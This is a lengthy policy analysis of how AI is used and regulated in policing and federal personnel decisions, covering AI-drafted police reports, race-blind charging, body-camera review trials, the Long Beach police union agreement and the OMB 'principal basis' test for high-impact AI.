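A draft may also alter what people remember. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report, which for some of them contained false details. The false details impaired their memory of the incident and changed how they perceived it. Actively looking for errors and watching body camera footage largely prevented this. The participants read about the incident rather than attending it, so the effect on officers could be smaller. Still, the result is troubling for any rule that relies on officers to correct the draft from memory.

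Newer models will presumably make fewer mistakes than the ones in these trials, but they still can't include details the microphone didn't pick up, such as the price tag hanging from the man's sleeve.

### Rules for AI-written reports

California has the most detailed law. Senator Jesse Arreguín's SB 524, in force since January 2026, added section 13663 to the state's penal code. According to AGORA's *California SB 524*, a police report written wholly or partly with AI must say so and name the program. The officer must sign the report to verify that the facts are correct. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and what footage the AI drew on.

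Keeping the draft is the most valuable part, because comparing it with the final report gives much better evidence of human review than a signature does. Draft One originally did not save its drafts, and according to EFF, an Axon representative called that a design choice. With both versions, a defense lawyer can see what the officer changed. If the draft states that the man confessed and the officer left that line alone, the lawyer can play the video and ask why. An agency could also compare drafts with final reports in bulk to find officers who never change a word.

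The law's definition of AI refers to systems that draft a narrative from camera footage or an officer's dictation. It might not cover an officer who types notes into an ordinary chatbot and pastes the answer into a report.

Utah's law, in effect since May 2025, would cover that officer. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies to any police report or other law enforcement record created with generative AI. The record must include a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they read it and reviewed it for accuracy. Utah doesn't require agencies to keep drafts, so there is little to check the certification against.

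Two California police departments have gone further than either state. The San Francisco Police Department's *Interim Department Artificial Intelligence Guidance* (2025) forbids using AI for anything an officer must attest to under penalty of perjury, including warrants and incident reports. This limit is sensible because the officer is swearing to personal knowledge. But the guidance presents the ban as a way to keep sensitive information out of AI tools, and the chief may suspend it to test report-writing technology. A vendor could address the stated concern by promising confidentiality, without making the reports any more accurate.

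The San Diego Police Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use and Prohibitions* (2026), a June order, bars generative AI from police reports, search warrants and all other official documents. The order cites unreliability and privacy as reasons. The city's general permission to use an AI tool doesn't count as department permission, but officers may keep using technology with AI components that has been through the city's surveillance approval process.

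Nobody has shown that AI drafts lead to more wrongful charges, so the trials don't clearly support a total ban, but they do suggest that a signature and a disclaimer are not enough. Adams recommends that officers start with their own notes or spoken account, let the software organize it, and then edit every sentence. A rule like this, which neither state has, would make officers record what they remember before the draft could interfere with their memory.

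### Taking race out of the file

AI can also help prosecutors through race-blind charging, in which software deletes details that could reveal a suspect's race before the prosecutor makes an initial decision.

San Francisco's district attorney began using a system of this kind in 2019. Alex Chohlas-Wood, Sharad Goel and colleagues built it and described it in *Blind Justice* (2021). The software removed explicit mentions of race, physical details such as hair and eye color, and the names of people and neighborhoods. Prosecutors read the redacted narrative and made a preliminary decision on whether to charge. They then saw the full file and made a final decision.

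After redaction, readers had difficulty guessing a suspect's race. Redaction did not substantially change how often prosecutors brought charges, which the researchers had expected because they had found little evidence that the office treated suspects of different races differently to begin with. Their study therefore shows that race-blind charging is practical, but not that it reduces bias. A study in an office with more evidence of racial bias would better test whether it does.

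California made the practice mandatory anyway. A law passed in 2022, now section 741 of the penal code, has required prosecutors since January 2025 to base an initial charging evaluation on redacted files. They may redact by hand or with software, and they may exclude some kinds of cases, including homicides and hate crimes. In the initial evaluation, prosecutors decide only whether to charge at all. They choose the specific charges in a second review, using the full file. In the case of the man with the coat, the prosecutor would be able to see his race before choosing between a felony and a misdemeanor.

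Redaction also can't correct a biased report. If an officer describes one shoplifter as "aggressive" and another, who behaved the same way, as "upset," both words will probably stay in the file. Redaction doesn't affect whom the police stopped, either.

California prosecutors must document the reason whenever the second review reverses the first. A reversal doesn't prove that race mattered, because the full file may contain video or other evidence that the first prosecutor never saw. But an office could compare the reversals by race and look closely at any pattern.

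## Reviewing police use of force: the Long Beach contract and body camera trials

Most police uses of force never reach a prosecutor. The officer's own department reviews them, and supervisors can now use software to search body camera video. In January 2026, Long Beach, California, agreed with its police union not to rely on AI to evaluate officers until the city has finished any bargaining that the law requires.

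### How a review runs

Suppose an officer fires a stun gun at a man running away from a traffic stop. Procedures differ between departments, but usually the officer must first report the force. A sergeant then collects the video, interviews the man, the officer and any witnesses, and writes a report on whether the force complied with the law and the department's policy. Commanders approve the findings or send them back. Many departments convene a board for the most serious cases, such as shootings, and a prosecutor separately considers criminal charges. If the department finds a violation, the chief can order anything from retraining to dismissal, and the officer can usually appeal.

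Human reviewers may be too close to the incidents they review. A member of the police oversight commission in Antioch, California, told Sivanandam that officers who had stood next to each other at an incident sometimes signed off on what happened there (*Calif. PD completes policy overhaul under DOJ oversight agreement*). Antioch's new policies separate the people in the field from those who review them.

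The legal standard comes from *Graham v. Connor* (1989). Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who felt an insulin reaction coming on, asked a friend to drive him to a store for orange juice. He saw a long line and hurried back out, and a police officer nearby found this suspicious. Officers stopped the car, handcuffed Graham and ignored his explanation, and he suffered a broken foot. The Supreme Court held that force during a stop or arrest must be objectively reasonable from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without the benefit of hindsight. A reviewer must therefore ask what the officers had reason to believe, setting aside the fact that Graham had done nothing wrong at the store.

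Under this test, judges consider the seriousness of the suspected crime, any immediate threat, and whether the person was resisting or fleeing. They don't consider the officer's motives. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court added that judges must consider what led up to the force, not only the moment when the officer felt threatened. States and departments can set stricter rules. Since 2020, for example, California has allowed deadly force only when an officer reasonably believes it is necessary.

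### What software can do in a review

Software could help at every step of the running man's case, though the later steps depend more on judgment.

| Step | What software can do | What calls for judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the incident | Search all the footage for signs of force, including force nobody reported | Whether a flagged clip deserves an inquiry |
| Assembling the record | Gather and synchronize the video, transcribe the audio | Where the incident began, and whom to interview |
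| Establishing the facts | Time the warning and the shot, compare the officer's report with the video | What the officer could see and hear, and which witnesses to believe |
| Applying the standard | List the relevant rules and similar past cases | Whether a reasonable officer would have fired |
| Choosing the outcome | Look up the discipline in past cases | Whether to retrain, suspend or dismiss the officer |

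Software might work out from the audio, for instance, that the officer shouted a warning 1.2 seconds before firing. A chatbot could also give an opinion on whether that was long enough for the man to stop, but deciding that is part of the reviewers' job.

Rules that look more mechanical also leave room for judgment. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) ties the force its agents may use to the kind of resistance they meet, as federal judge Sara Ellis explains in *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* (2025). Its policy defines resistance as "active" if a person's physical efforts appear intended to thwart the agent's control. The video shows that the man ran, but someone has to decide how his running would have appeared to an officer.

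In experiments that Eugene Caruso and colleagues published in 2016, people who watched a shooting in slow motion judged it more deliberate than people who watched it at normal speed did. Software that picks out three seconds of video and slows them down may therefore influence the finding even if it doesn't recommend one. It may also leave out the minutes before the shot, which reviewers need to see under *Barnes*.

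### What Long Beach agreed to

The Long Beach restriction is a single sentence in a letter attached to the city's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the Long Beach Police Officers Association. Under it, the police department "shall not rely on AI to evaluate the performance or discipline" of any union member until it has completed "any required meet and confer obligations."

California's Meyers-Milias-Brown Act requires cities to "meet and confer", or bargain in good faith, with their unions over pay, hours and working conditions, but the two sides don't have to agree. If they deadlock, the union can ask for a panel to investigate and recommend terms, after which the city can generally impose its last offer. The union can therefore delay AI evaluation but probably can't veto it.

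The word "required" leaves some room to argue that the city doesn't have to bargain at all. In *Claremont Police Officers Association v. City of Claremont* (2006), the California Supreme Court ruled that a city did not have to bargain before making officers record the race of drivers they stopped, as part of a racial profiling study. Software that could lead to officers losing their jobs would affect their working conditions far more than recording that data did, so Long Beach would probably have to bargain over it.

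The contract runs from October 1, 2025, to September 30, 2028, but the restriction has no fixed end date and could end much sooner if the city opened talks. Once the restriction ended, nothing in the letter would stop the department from letting software carry out an entire evaluation. In that respect the restriction is weaker than a sole basis test, which would permanently require something besides AI output.

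Until then, a lot depends on what "rely on" means. The Long Beach Post reported that the department may not use AI to review body camera footage and flag possible misconduct, but the letter doesn't mention cameras or flagging. The department could argue that a sergeant who watches a flagged clip and reaches her own conclusion is relying on the video, not on AI. The union could reply that she would not have opened the video without the flag.

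The letter doesn't mention force either, but a finding that an officer broke the force policy can lead to discipline, so the letter probably applies to the department's own reviews. It doesn't bind county prosecutors or, read literally, the city's separate police oversight office. The union represents ranks up to lieutenant, so the letter doesn't protect commanders and chiefs.

Most of the deal is about pay. Officers get raises of 3%, 4% and 5%, which compound to about 12.5%. Smaller additions include an extra 3% for officers with an intermediate training certificate, according to PublicCEO's *Long Beach Reaches Tentative Labor Agreement with Long Beach Police Officers Association* (2026). Signal Tribune's *Long Beach police union and City announce new $24M three-year labor deal* puts the cost at $24 million. The city hopes the contract will help fill a department with a 17% vacancy rate.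 The deal also gives the city a settled contract until after the 2028 Olympics, during which Long Beach will host 11 events.

The union gained a written promise that the department won't start using AI to evaluate officers without talking to the union first. The city gave up little, because state law probably required it to bargain anyway, and it can still adopt the software later.

### Protection for officers, or footage nobody watches

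The union's president, Rich Chambers, told the Long Beach Post that the request wasn't a response to any particular software. He said the union opposes anything that would "encroach on the responsibilities of human employees," such as a supervisor's job of watching footage or reading reports to judge whether an officer acted appropriately.

In early 2023, Seattle's police union learned from news reports that the department was trying Truleo, software that transcribes body camera audio and rates how professionally officers speak. The union's president, Mike Solan, said in NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024) that the department had been spying on officers. He wanted the union contract to govern Truleo's use, but didn't object to the software itself. The department canceled its contract with Truleo in 2023.

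Officers also have reason to worry about what the software measures. Truleo gives them credit toward "professionalism" for using more than 25 words to explain something, according to Ian Adams, who has studied it and led the Manchester trial of AI-drafted reports. An officer who lost a promotion over a word count would have a fair complaint. Bargaining gives the union a chance to learn about such formulas before they affect officers' careers.

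Supervisors have no time for most of the work Chambers wants to protect. Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University, says in Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?* that departments, communities and prosecutors often review less than 5% of footage. Dallas police alone record an estimated 200,000 videos a month, according to *Multi-Modal Analysis of Body-Worn Camera Recordings* (2026), a report to the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency. Reviewing 5% of them would leave about 190,000 unwatched each month.

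Body cameras may have little effect if nobody reviews the footage. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) randomly assigned cameras among 2,224 officers in Washington, DC, and followed them for at least seven months. The cameras had no meaningful effect on use of force or complaints. One possible explanation is that officers didn't expect anyone to watch the footage.

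A supervisor will probably watch the video when an officer reports using force. Review is more likely to miss force that nobody reports. If the officer who fired the stun gun files no report and the man doesn't complain, no sergeant has a reason to look. Software could find that clip, but according to the newspaper's reading of the contract, Long Beach isn't allowed to use it that way until bargaining ends.

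The people in the footage also have an interest, but they take no part in the bargaining. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a law review article about Truleo, argues that the public should own the footage and that elected officials should authorize tools like Truleo after independent testing. Long Beach's council did vote on the contract, but as a package in which pay was the main item.

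### What the trials measured

Adams, McLean and Alpert's *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (*Criminology*, 2026) reports two randomized trials that tested whether officers behave differently when AI reviews their body camera footage. Both trials were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans in advance. One took place at the police department in Aurora, Colorado, which was under a consent decree (a court-enforced agreement to reform). The other took place at the sheriff's office in Richland County, South Carolina, which had no such outside oversight.

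Aurora's officers had significantly fewer encounters that fell below professional standards, while Richland's deputies had more that were highly professional. According to a summary released before publication, incidents of profanity, insults, threats and inappropriate language fell by 57% among 220 Aurora officers over six months (The Denver Post, *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*), and highly professional behavior nearly doubled among the Richland deputies whom Truleo monitored (NHPR). Perhaps officers under a consent decree care more about avoiding trouble and others care more about earning praise, but two agencies are too few to tell. Aurora had stopped using the software before it learned of the results.

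These results are encouraging, but they concern officers' language rather than their use of force. Officers can also get higher professionalism ratings by learning the formula, and some told the researchers that they were deliberately using it that way. Adams wondered whether this matters, and it probably doesn't to a driver who learns why an officer stopped her.

Better explanations might prevent some force. The psychologist Jennifer Eberhardt and her team analyzed nearly 600 traffic stops in Oakland, California, and found that stops were more likely to escalate when officers began with orders instead of reasons. But officers may give orders first because they already expect trouble, so this doesn't prove that giving reasons first would have prevented escalation.

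White and Aili Malm ran a trial in Arizona that did measure force. They randomly assigned officers in Apache Junction and Casa Grande, whose departments together had just under 100 officers, to work with or without Truleo for six months. They published the results in *Criminology & Public Policy* as *AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers*. Officers with Truleo were more likely to earn high professionalism ratings, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction and in some analyses that combined the two departments, but the combined result was sensitive to corrections for multiple comparisons.

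Those corrections matter because the trial compared at least six outcomes, including complaints, stops and arrests. If Truleo had no effect on any of them and the outcomes were independent, there would be about a 26% chance of at least one statistically significant result at the usual 5% threshold. Officers also use force fairly rarely, so a few incidents could change the result in departments this small.

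The trial's funding is another reason to repeat it. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, supported the research with a $501,238 grant that also covered a trial at Arizona's state police. It discloses that it has given money to Truleo and to local governments that want to use the company's tools.

The National Institute of Justice project instead tested whether software and people rate the same video alike. Its software, TrustStat, analyzes speech and nonverbal cues for four elements of what researchers call procedural justice: neutrality, participation, trust and respect. The researchers had 66 people rate ten videos from the Dallas police. Thirty were community members, 13 were police supervisors, and 23 were faculty members or graduate students. The three groups' median ratings ranged from 90.5 to 93.0, and TrustStat's was 89.49. None of the differences was statistically significant.

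Residents and police supervisors gave reassuringly similar ratings. The evidence for TrustStat is weaker, because the researchers chose the ten videos deliberately and a test this small could easily miss a real difference. Medians can also be similar when ratings of individual videos differ widely. If people gave five videos 70, 80, 90, 95 and 99, and software gave the same videos 99, 95, 90, 80 and 70, both medians would be 90, even though the software gave its highest score to the video people rated lowest. The company that built TrustStat also took part in the research.

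TrustStat doesn't rate whether force was justified. An officer can politely explain a stop and then fire a stun gun without legal justification, while another who swears at a man with a knife may be using force lawfully. The trials support using software to coach officers and perhaps to choose clips for supervisors to watch, but not using its scores as evidence in a force review. In their next agreement, Long Beach and its union could allow the searches but keep the scores out of disciplinary files.

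### Auditing a department instead of an officer

AI can also look for patterns across a department without rating anyone in it. Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2026) used it this way in New York City in *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?* A federal court ruled in 2013 that the city's police were stopping and frisking people unconstitutionally. The court appointed a monitor and later approved the study.

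New York courts sort police encounters into levels. At Level 1, an officer may ask someone for information. At Level 3, the officer detains the person, which requires reasonable suspicion and a written report. Without the report, the stop won't show up in the department's records. The researchers transcribed body camera audio and trained models to recognize Level 3 stops from the transcripts.

The models identified stops with over 80% accuracy and undocumented stops with over 70%, according to the University of Michigan's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities* (2026). Reviewers who watched only the quarter of the footage chosen by the models could find more than half of the undocumented stops that earlier manual audits had identified. If 1,000 videos contained 100 undocumented stops, reviewers would find about 25 of them in a random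 250 videos and more than 50 in the 250 chosen by the models. The remaining videos could still contain almost half the stops, so a monitor should sample those too.

The study also examined how officers ask for permission to search. Consent has to be voluntary, and the department's patrol guide gives officers wording to use. Officers said the word "search" in about 46% of these encounters and "consent" in about 13%. They used both words and asked a question to confirm that the person agreed in only 3.2%. Officers also used more commands, casual language and profanity with Black and Hispanic people than with white people.

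A model that is wrong about one video in five is too unreliable for judging officers. Using it to choose videos for an audit would do much less harm, because a mistaken flag takes a reviewer only a few minutes to check. Even Long Beach might be able to run such an audit, since it would not evaluate individual officers, and under the *Claremont* decision the city might not have to bargain over it. But if a reviewer found an unreported stop, the department might want to discipline the officer, and the argument over "rely on" would begin again. The New York researchers studied stops, so someone would still have to test whether the method can find unreported force.

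### A force report written with ChatGPT

AI can also affect a review through the officer's own report. In the fall of 2025, journalists, protesters and clergy in the Chicago area sued over the tear gas, pepper balls and other force that federal immigration agents had used on them. Judge Ellis compared the agents' reports with the video and found the government's evidence "simply not credible." One agent had written that protesters were growing more hostile, but the video showed them just standing there when agents first used force. Other agents reported that a cyclist had thrown a bike at them, but the video showed that the agents had taken a protester's bike and thrown it aside.

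In a footnote to her November 20 opinion, Ellis described another body camera video, in which an agent asked ChatGPT to compile a narrative for a report from a brief sentence about an encounter and several images. She wrote that, to the extent that agents write their force reports this way, it further undermines their credibility and may explain why the reports are inaccurate. She identified only this one instance and didn't trace any particular false statement to ChatGPT.

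The practice is especially damaging in a force report because the legal standard depends on what a reasonable officer would have perceived. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association, told a conference that "the language model was not there, only the officer was," according to Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* A sentence and a few pictures can't convey what the agent saw, heard and feared. If ChatGPT adds a plausible threat, a reviewer may judge the force against a perception nobody had. Adams's advice that officers start with their own account matters even more here than in an ordinary police report.

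Mistakes in these reports can spread into sworn statements to a court. A CBP official who gave such a statement about the protesters' behavior testified that he had based much of it on use-of-force reports, along with an uncertain amount of video. Nobody showed that ChatGPT had written any of the reports he used, but he would have had no obvious way to tell if it had.

The Seventh Circuit paused Ellis's injunction limiting the agents' use of force, finding it too broad, and the plaintiffs asked to drop the case after most of the agents had left Chicago. In *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* (2026), two of the three appeals judges voted on March 5 to vacate the injunction and dismiss the appeal. They considered the injunction's factual and legal basis open to debate and noted that, because the plaintiffs had dropped the case, no appeals court could decide whether Ellis was right to disbelieve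 all of the government's witnesses. Judge Frank Easterbrook dissented, arguing that the court should have dismissed the appeal without vacating the injunction because neither side wanted to continue.

The appeals court didn't mention ChatGPT. Its decision leaves no binding rule on AI in force reports but doesn't cast doubt on what the agent did in the video.

### Deciding to use force

A department can spend weeks reviewing a use of force, but an officer may have only seconds to decide on it, and no review can undo a death. Atlanta councilmember Liliana Bakhtiari wants to keep AI out of the decision to use force. Her proposed H.A.L.T. Act (Human Authority over Lethal Technology) would prohibit the city from buying or accepting weaponized AI systems and autonomous weapons, according to WSB-TV's *As AI in policing grows more powerful, Atlanta leaders debate* (2026). The city isn't considering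 any such technology now, but an executive at Axon, which makes Tasers, has discussed drones that could fire them. Bakhtiari says her proposal would ban those drones.

Despite its name, the proposal bans a tool rather than reserving a decision for humans. It could keep an armed drone out of Atlanta even if an officer aimed and fired it remotely. A rule that reserved only the decision to fire would allow that drone. The city would then have to judge how much an officer had decided if software picked the target and the officer had two seconds to press a button. The ban avoids that problem, but it might also prevent police from using a remote stun gun to end a standoff in which they would otherwise have shot someone.

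## Hiring, discipline and fitness for duty: the federal "principal basis" test

After reviewing an officer's use of force, a police department may discipline her or send her to a psychologist to find out whether she can keep working. Those are personnel decisions, as was the decision to hire her. The federal government has detailed guidance on AI in such decisions, and most of it depends on whether AI output is "a principal basis" for the result. The guidance covers only federal agencies, so it would apply to a Border Patrol agent but not to a city police officer or firefighter.

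### When AI counts as high-impact

The test comes from memorandum M-25-21, signed by the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of six things:

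- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information.

An agency therefore has to ask how much the AI contributed and how much the decision matters. The wording is "a principal basis," so a decision can have two, such as a test score and an interview.

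Vought also lists 15 categories of use that agencies should presume to be high-impact. The employment category covers the terms and conditions of federal jobs, including "performance management, hiring or termination, or recommending disciplinary action." The law enforcement category includes identifying suspects, forecasting crime, and decisions about bail and sentencing. The benefits category includes deciding who is eligible, detecting fraud and imposing penalties.

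The presumption applies to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision in one of these categories, so an agency could argue that it doesn't have to presume anything until it has determined that the AI is a principal basis. Footnote 27 also allows AI to be part of the process in a listed category without being high-impact, if its output isn't actually a principal basis for the decision. But Vought also says that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency can't avoid the label just by adding a reviewer.

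Agencies that use high-impact AI must follow seven minimum practices:

- test it before deployment
- complete an impact assessment, which needs an independent reviewer from within the agency and a signature from whoever accepts the risk
- monitor it for harm after deployment
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe
- offer affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
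- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

If an agency can't comply, it must stop using the AI. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a practice after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year.

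### What changed from the 2024 memo

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, a Biden administration memo that divided risky AI into "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" uses. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), the earlier memo, already used "principal basis" in both definitions. The bigger change was to the presumption, which under M-24-10 applied whenever an agency used AI to "control or significantly influence" a listed decision. An AI summary that shaped a hiring manager's opinion of an applicant could easily meet that standard.

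Only the chief AI officer could set aside the earlier memo's presumption. Under the newer memo, another "appropriate agency official" can do so by sending written notice to the chief AI officer, who may revisit the finding. The newer memo also dropped requirements to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, to let them opt out of AI where practicable, and to test for significant disparities between demographic groups.

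The two memos state the waiver standard in nearly identical words, although Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, argues that the newer version is more permissive. The article argues more convincingly that agencies now design more of their own procedures, and that small agencies may lack the staff to do it well.

M-25-21 was still the controlling text when the government's personnel office issued its hiring guidance in late August 2026. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to include new terms in their contracts for language models, but it does not address when AI counts as high-impact.

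### How agencies have applied the test

In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI and labeled 445 of them high-impact, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). They presumed another 110 to be high-impact but decided they weren't, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists. Of those that had carried a rights or safety label, 175 became high-impact and 32 did not. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of these cases, the agency said the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision, which is a narrower test than "a principal basis." Eight other uses gained the high-impact label. So the new wording has changed the classification of few systems so far, at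 least among those Brookings could track.

Two agencies in the Department of Homeland Security have interpreted the test in opposite ways. Immigration and Customs Enforcement classified AI uses as not high-impact when their output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection classified similar uses as high-impact, while noting that the output was not the sole basis for any action. A person's protection from a faulty system could therefore depend on which agency stopped them.

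Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put the minimum practices in place. Many seem to have had a lot left to do, since more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 lists lacked some of the required information about safeguards. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. It reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the missing information for 90 deployed uses and had retired four others or moved them back to development. The Department of Energy had relabeled two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them. Homeland Security, Justice and several other departments had posted no update.

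Waivers were rare, perhaps because an agency that can relabel a system as not high-impact has little need for one. Relabeling also reduces what the public can learn, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to answer questions about testing, monitoring and appeals only for deployed uses they have judged high-impact.

### The personnel office's advice on hiring

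The federal government takes an average of 87 days to hire someone, according to the chief information officer of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), quoted in Government Executive (2026). The administration wants to reduce that to 80. In the August 27 memo, OPM's director, Scott Kupor, warns agencies that they may be making hiring slower and worse by not using AI.

Kupor treats four kinds of software use as generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements and related material, helping officials evaluate applicants, checking a file for missing paperwork before a final offer, and analyzing past hiring. Each has conditions. For example, software may draft interview questions, but someone must validate them against the actual duties of the job before applicants answer them. Otherwise, the agency should treat the drafting as high-impact. In the paperwork check, staff must verify any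 flag that could cost a candidate the job, and an official's certification is still required when the software flags nothing.

Analyzing past hiring qualifies because no decision about an individual depends on the results, and the paperwork check qualifies because it only flags problems for staff to follow up. For drafting and evaluating applicants, the reasoning depends on what the official does. If the official independently reviews the record, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, the official's own work justifies the decision, and the AI output is generally not a principal basis, even if it was useful. If the official approves the output without doing that work, the justification still comes from the AI.

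### One résumé, three officials

Suppose an agency requires a year of inspection experience for a warehouse safety inspector job. One applicant spent two years inspecting grain elevators, but her job title was "operations associate." The software's summary lists no inspection experience, and the software recommends rejecting her. This kind of screening is presumed high-impact, so the agency has to document why its process is an exception.

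The first official opens the résumé, finds the grain elevators and keeps the applicant under consideration. The AI output is not a principal basis for that decision. It also would not have been one if he had agreed with the software and rejected her, as long as he had checked the whole application against the requirement and could point to what in it justified the rejection.

The second official reads only the AI summary, which doesn't mention grain elevators, and signs the rejection. That makes the AI output a principal basis for the decision. The official might believe that reading the résumé would have led to the same answer, but nothing in the record supports that belief.

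The third official writes that the applicant "lacks the required experience in conducting inspections," which is the software's reason in slightly different words. Under Kupor's memo, the AI output remains a principal basis if the rationale merely restates the AI's own without independent verification. But an official who has read the résumé may also agree with the software and give the reason in similar words. To distinguish the two cases, the rationale must cite the specific application material and job factors it relies on.

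An official's citations are weaker evidence of reading than they seem, because the software must also identify the documents behind each of its findings. The third official could copy those references and produce a file that looks like the first official's. An auditor would catch the mistake only by opening the résumé.

The test also conflicts with the goal of hiring faster. An official who spends ten minutes on each of 400 applications needs about 67 hours, compared with less than seven hours to read a one-minute summary of each. Software can save some time by pointing the official to the right page, but most of the savings come from not reading the file, which makes the use high-impact.

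An agency could accept the label and let officials rely on the summaries, after testing them and giving rejected applicants a way to get human review. For a job with hundreds of applicants, this might be more honest than claiming someone read every page.

### Scores and rankings

Agencies often rate applicants under a crediting plan, which assigns points to each kind of experience or skill. Software can apply the plan and rank the applicants. Kupor also presumes this use is high-impact, but says the software's output is typically not a principal basis for the decision if an official certifies the plan and the results after reviewing the whole application, and can trace each score to the plan and the applicant's own answers. The official must be able to confirm that the score is "the one the adopted plan yields."

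If nobody can trace or review how the software reached a score, the output is likely a principal basis even if an official certifies it. The same is true if AI is the only scorer and the official has no reviewable basis for certifying its work.

This approach works well for arithmetic. If a plan gives five points for each year of experience, anyone can check that three years earned 15, and software that only does this multiplication isn't the basis for hiring someone. The approach works less well if the plan gives up to ten points for "sound judgment." One careful reader might give an answer six points and another eight. An official can agree that the software's seven is reasonable, but can't confirm that it is the score the plan requires. If only the top ten applicants go to the hiring manager, a one-point difference could decide whether an applicant is considered.

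The official may also review how a score was derived "in summary form." If the same software writes the summary, the official may be checking a plausible explanation rather than the actual reason for the score. A better check would be to have a person score a random sample of applications without seeing the software's scores, then compare the two sets.

### Who checks the reviewer

A good argument for the test is that it looks at what officials actually do. All three officials in the résumé example would satisfy a rule that merely required a human signature, but only the first satisfies this one. The test also spares agencies from writing an impact assessment for every minor tool. Even when a use is not high-impact, agencies must still validate their hiring assessments, apply veterans' preference correctly, accommodate disabilities and let applicants they find ineligible ask for reconsideration.

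Critics think the test leaves out too much. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, told FedScoop it was "extremely narrow as a definition." Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said it can be hard to tell whether something is a principal basis. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That is easier to answer, but the answer would be yes even for software that only puts every résumé in the same format. The 2024 phrase "significantly influence" seems a reasonable compromise.

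Another problem is that agencies decide for themselves whether their use of the software is high-impact. The office that wants to hire faster may also describe how carefully its officials will review the software's work. Kupor supplies model language for the finding, with a box to check for "not high-impact." OMB sees these findings on request. Applicants can't use either memo to challenge a finding in court, because neither gives them enforceable rights.

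More seriously, an agency that finds its officials really do review the record no longer has to carry out the testing, independent review and monitoring that M-25-21 requires for high-impact AI, which are the safeguards most likely to show whether the finding is correct. Kupor partly addresses this by telling agencies to sample the software's results for accuracy, and the model language provides for a reassessment if audits show that human review isn't working. But sampling the software's accuracy doesn't show whether officials opened the files, and the memo says it isn't meant to add to OMB's requirements, so it is unclear whether an agency that skipped the audits would break any rule.

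OMB could fix much of this by requiring agencies to monitor every presumed high-impact use, even those they later decide are not high-impact. An agency could record how often officials open the original application and how often they disagree with the software. It could also plant a few wrong summaries, such as one that leaves out the grain elevators, and see whether anyone notices. A flat ban on using AI for hiring decisions, like Heber City's, makes these checks unnecessary but gives up the software's help.

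### Who can find an employee unfit

Kupor's memo is about hiring, so agencies that want to use AI in discipline have to apply OMB's test without the worked examples. They are also bound by *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), in which the Supreme Court held that before a government dismisses an employee who has a legal right to keep the job, it must give notice of the charges, explain the evidence and let the employee respond. An employee can't respond to a risk score of 87 unless someone explains what produced it.

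Fitness for duty is partly a medical question, so under the law a clinician usually examines the employee and an official decides what to do about the findings. If a firefighter with a back injury wants to return to work, a doctor assesses whether he can lift and climb, and the fire department then decides whether to put him back on duty, change his duties or start the process of removing him.

California law requires a licensed physician to assess a peace officer's physical condition, and a psychiatrist or psychologist with at least five years of relevant experience to evaluate the officer's emotional and mental condition. Federal agencies can order a psychiatric examination only in limited circumstances, such as when a general medical examination has found no physical explanation for an employee's troubling behavior.

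These rules come close to reserving the medical finding to a person, although they weren't written with AI in mind. A psychologist can use software to score a questionnaire, but the software has no license and can't sign the evaluation. It is harder to say whether a psychologist who signs an AI-written evaluation has really done the evaluation, and the same problem arises with the officials who screen résumés.

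Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer can require a current employee to take a medical examination only if it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Under the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidance, the test is whether the employer reasonably believes, based on objective evidence, that a medical condition will impair the employee's ability to do essential parts of the job or make the employee a direct threat.

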